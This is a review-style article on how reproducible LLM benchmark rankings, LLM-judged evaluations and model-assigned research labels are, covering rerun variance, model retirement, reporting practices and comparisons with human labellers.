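
### Rankings that change on a rerun

Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.7. They ran the test three times for each combination of two languages and two prompting styles, which gave 12 single-run rankings. In 10 of these, at least one pair of models was in a different order than in the ranking based on all three runs.

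This test is strict because eight models make 28 pairs and a single swap fails it. The extra runs never changed which models differed significantly from the leader. Using two runs removed about 83 percent of the swaps, but this probably overstates the benefit, since those two runs also supplied two thirds of the data for the reference ranking.

Using three runs instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5 percent. The reduction would have been 42 percent if run-to-run variation were the only source of error, so most of the error probably came from differences between the problems.

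*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with 16 models and 99 programming problems. On about 80 percent of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval by 14 percent for the typical model and by at most 23 percent for any model. Of the 15 pairs of neighboring models in the ranking, 12 were too close to separate.

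Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results. That mistake made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

Many rankings have a model judge the answers, which adds another source of variation. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four such judges ten times at temperature zero. About 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped, but the models in its top group stayed the same in every rerun. With two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five models changed in roughly half of the pairs of reruns.

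Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the expected model won in every rerun for 12 of the pairs. It won under every judge that evaluated the pair in only 8.

Run-to-run variation matters much less when the gaps between models are large. In *QuantEval* (2026), which tests financial skills, three models' scores on questions and reasoning had standard deviations below half a point across runs. On a programming measure, the standard deviation was below 2.6 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 led a small Qwen model by more than 50 points, so ranking those two does not require many runs.

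### How many runs to make

Advice on how many runs to do ranges from two to about a hundred. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend at least two, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three, and Ayyagari asks for at least five from each judge. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times.

A few runs are usually enough to estimate an average score, because after that, most of the error comes from the choice of questions. But a few runs can easily miss rare failures, which are more likely to appear in a hundred runs.

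*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) tells researchers to base the number of runs on the variation they observe and sets no fixed number. This is the most sensible rule, since running a small sample three times will often show whether the study needs more runs.

### Labels that models assign to research data

Researchers also use models to label documents, for example by marking which sentences in a company report are about the future, and then use the labels to test hypotheses. Wang and Wang tested whether this kind of work can be repeated by doing 50 identical runs of OpenAI models on the same financial texts over 50 days. When marking sentences about the future, two of the models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, gave the same label in all 50 runs for more than 92 percent of the sentences.

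Wang and Wang then simulated how variation between runs would affect later statistical analysis, and 97.35 percent of the conclusions about statistical significance were correct. The simulation used the lengths of model-written summaries, not the labels, so this result is weaker evidence about labelled data than it appears.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and different prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. When checked against human labels, about 31 percent of the conclusions were wrong with the most capable models and half with the small ones. The errors were more often missed effects than false ones.

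The 31 percent comes from realistic hypotheses that the researchers wrote themselves, so it does not measure how many published findings failed. It does not measure instability either, because if a model mislabels the same documents on every run, a second team can reproduce the study and reach the same wrong conclusion.

Changing the prompt or model also gives a dishonest researcher more freedom than rerunning does. Wang and Wang consider the risk of G-hacking (rerunning a model and reporting only the favorable results) low for most of their tasks. But Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among models and a handful of rewordings.

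Identical reruns conflict more often when the model carries out the whole analysis. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analyzed each simulated financial dataset three times and reached a yes-or-no conclusion each time. For the models called Opus, Sol and Terra, two runs on the same dataset disagreed 12 percent, 15 percent and 20 percent of the time, respectively. Qwen3-32B's three runs all agreed on only 45 percent of the datasets with no real effect and 15 percent of those with a small one. This implies that about 47 percent of its pairs of runs conflicted, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

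Averaging repeated answers may not help when models are used for data analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that when data-analysis prompts were run ten times in each configuration, the estimates fell into clusters, possibly because the models prepared the data in different ways. An average of two clusters could be a number that no single analysis would produce.

### Attempts to repeat published studies

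Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to provide complete code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The results of two reproduced only partially, and those of the other three did not reproduce.

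Missing or broken materials therefore stopped most of the attempts before the model could give a different answer. Five studies are too few to estimate a failure rate for the field. The three failures have several possible causes, including random variation, changes to the models and gaps in the materials.

### Models and web pages that are no longer there

Batch-invariant serving can repeat a calculation only if the same model is still available and receives the same text. Users of commercial services often cannot count on either. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) lists silent model updates among the reasons that outputs change when the prompt and visible settings stay the same.

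For *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), Pu, Chang and colleagues sent 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, three times each through ChatGPT and three times each through OpenAI's developer interface (API). When they returned in August to test ChatGPT's health feature, the GPT-5.4 setting had disappeared from ChatGPT. The paper appeared in September, so readers could not repeat the GPT-5.4 tests in ChatGPT.

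Even when a model remains available through the API, it is an imperfect substitute for the ChatGPT app, which adds instructions and settings that OpenAI does not fully disclose. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API.

The medical content differed less. For each pair of answers, Pu and colleagues calculated what share of the clinical concepts found in at least one answer appeared in both. For GPT-5.3, this share averaged 61.5 percent between ChatGPT and the API, and 65.3 percent between reruns through the same route. Most of the difference in content therefore appeared even when the researchers changed nothing.

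Web search makes answers even harder to repeat exactly. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, two answers to the same question through the same route had only 17 to 18 percent of their cited pages in common. Answers cited between four and five pages on average, so a typical pair shared one or two. If a researcher repeats the question a year later, those pages may also have changed.

A model's name may not identify a fixed version. Pu and colleagues accessed GPT-5.3 through a name ending in "latest", so they relied on OpenAI's release notes to rule out an update between April and August. Ayyagari also used undated names, but checked that the service reported the same version throughout. He had planned to include an older Gemini model, but it was withdrawn from the platform during the study.

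*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) recommends using models that researchers can save and include with their data and code. This is the best protection against a model being retired or updated without notice, but it does not help researchers who want to study the commercial chatbots that patients use.

### What a repeatable report records

Readers can recompute a study's numbers only if they have every raw answer from the model. To put the same questions to the model again, they need a full account of how the researchers obtained those answers.

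| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and whether access was through an app or an API | The same model can answer differently in each |
| Date of each run | Providers update and retire models |
| Full prompt, settings and tools | Any of them can change the answer |
| Number of runs, including discarded ones | Shows whether the researchers picked a favorable run |
| Every raw output, with any web pages used | Lets others check the results after the model or the pages have gone |

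The 2026 guideline for political and social science covers much of this list. Under it, researchers should report the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings, software and access date. They should also do several runs and report how much the results varied. Charles Ranson, the expert witness in *Weber*, could not have reported even the prompt.

Measuring how much a model's answers vary requires running each question more than once, however thorough the records are. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026) logs the model identifier, settings, time and a digital fingerprint of each results file, but ran every question only once, so its log can't be used to measure that variation.

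Storing a model's outputs lets others check a study after the model is no longer available. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) comes with every model response, so anyone can recompute its numbers for free. Repeating the experiment would cost about $139. Bellibatlu and colleagues also released full transcripts of their clinical agents' runs, so others can apply a different rule for when two orders count as the same.

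Machine-learning conferences have begun to ask about variation in results, though not always about reruns. A checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions about whether results have error bars, which sources of variation the bars cover, and how the authors calculated them. It sets no minimum number of runs for the error bars.

Researchers also need to decide in advance what counts as a successful repeat. The social science guideline suggests accepting results within a margin, such as two standard deviations around the original average, instead of requiring identical outputs. This is reasonable, but it makes unstable studies easier to replicate. If the original runs had a standard deviation of 10 points, a new score 19 points away would pass. The guideline partly addresses this by also recommending that the repeat show similar variation and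 similar disagreement on individual items.

Researchers cannot record instructions that a company keeps hidden. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health assistants to provide an API that reproduces what users receive. Without one, they argue, outside tests may measure a different product from the one patients use.

### Human judgments do not repeat exactly either

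People don't repeat their work exactly either, so it may seem unfair to demand this of models. Wang and Wang compared models with financial experts who had labelled the tone of news sentences. The models were more consistent than the experts on over half of the sentences, and the experts were more consistent on fewer than 9 percent. Wang and Wang also cite a study by Pérignon and colleagues in which researchers could reproduce only 52 percent of finance results exactly, even with the original code and documentation.

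This is a good argument against requiring identical outputs but a weaker one for replacing human labels, because it compares different people with reruns of one model, as the comparisons with panels of doctors do. The models' labels also agreed 96.8 to 98.3 percent of the time on sentences that divided the experts, so they don't show where the experts disagreed.

Human labelling also has the practical advantage that a future team can train new people with the original written instructions, whereas it cannot rerun a commercial model that the provider has withdrawn. Researchers can also use a modest set of human labels to check any later model. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when human and model labels were combined without a statistical correction. Small samples can still miss real effects,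 and even with 1,000 human labels, about a fifth of all conclusions were wrong.
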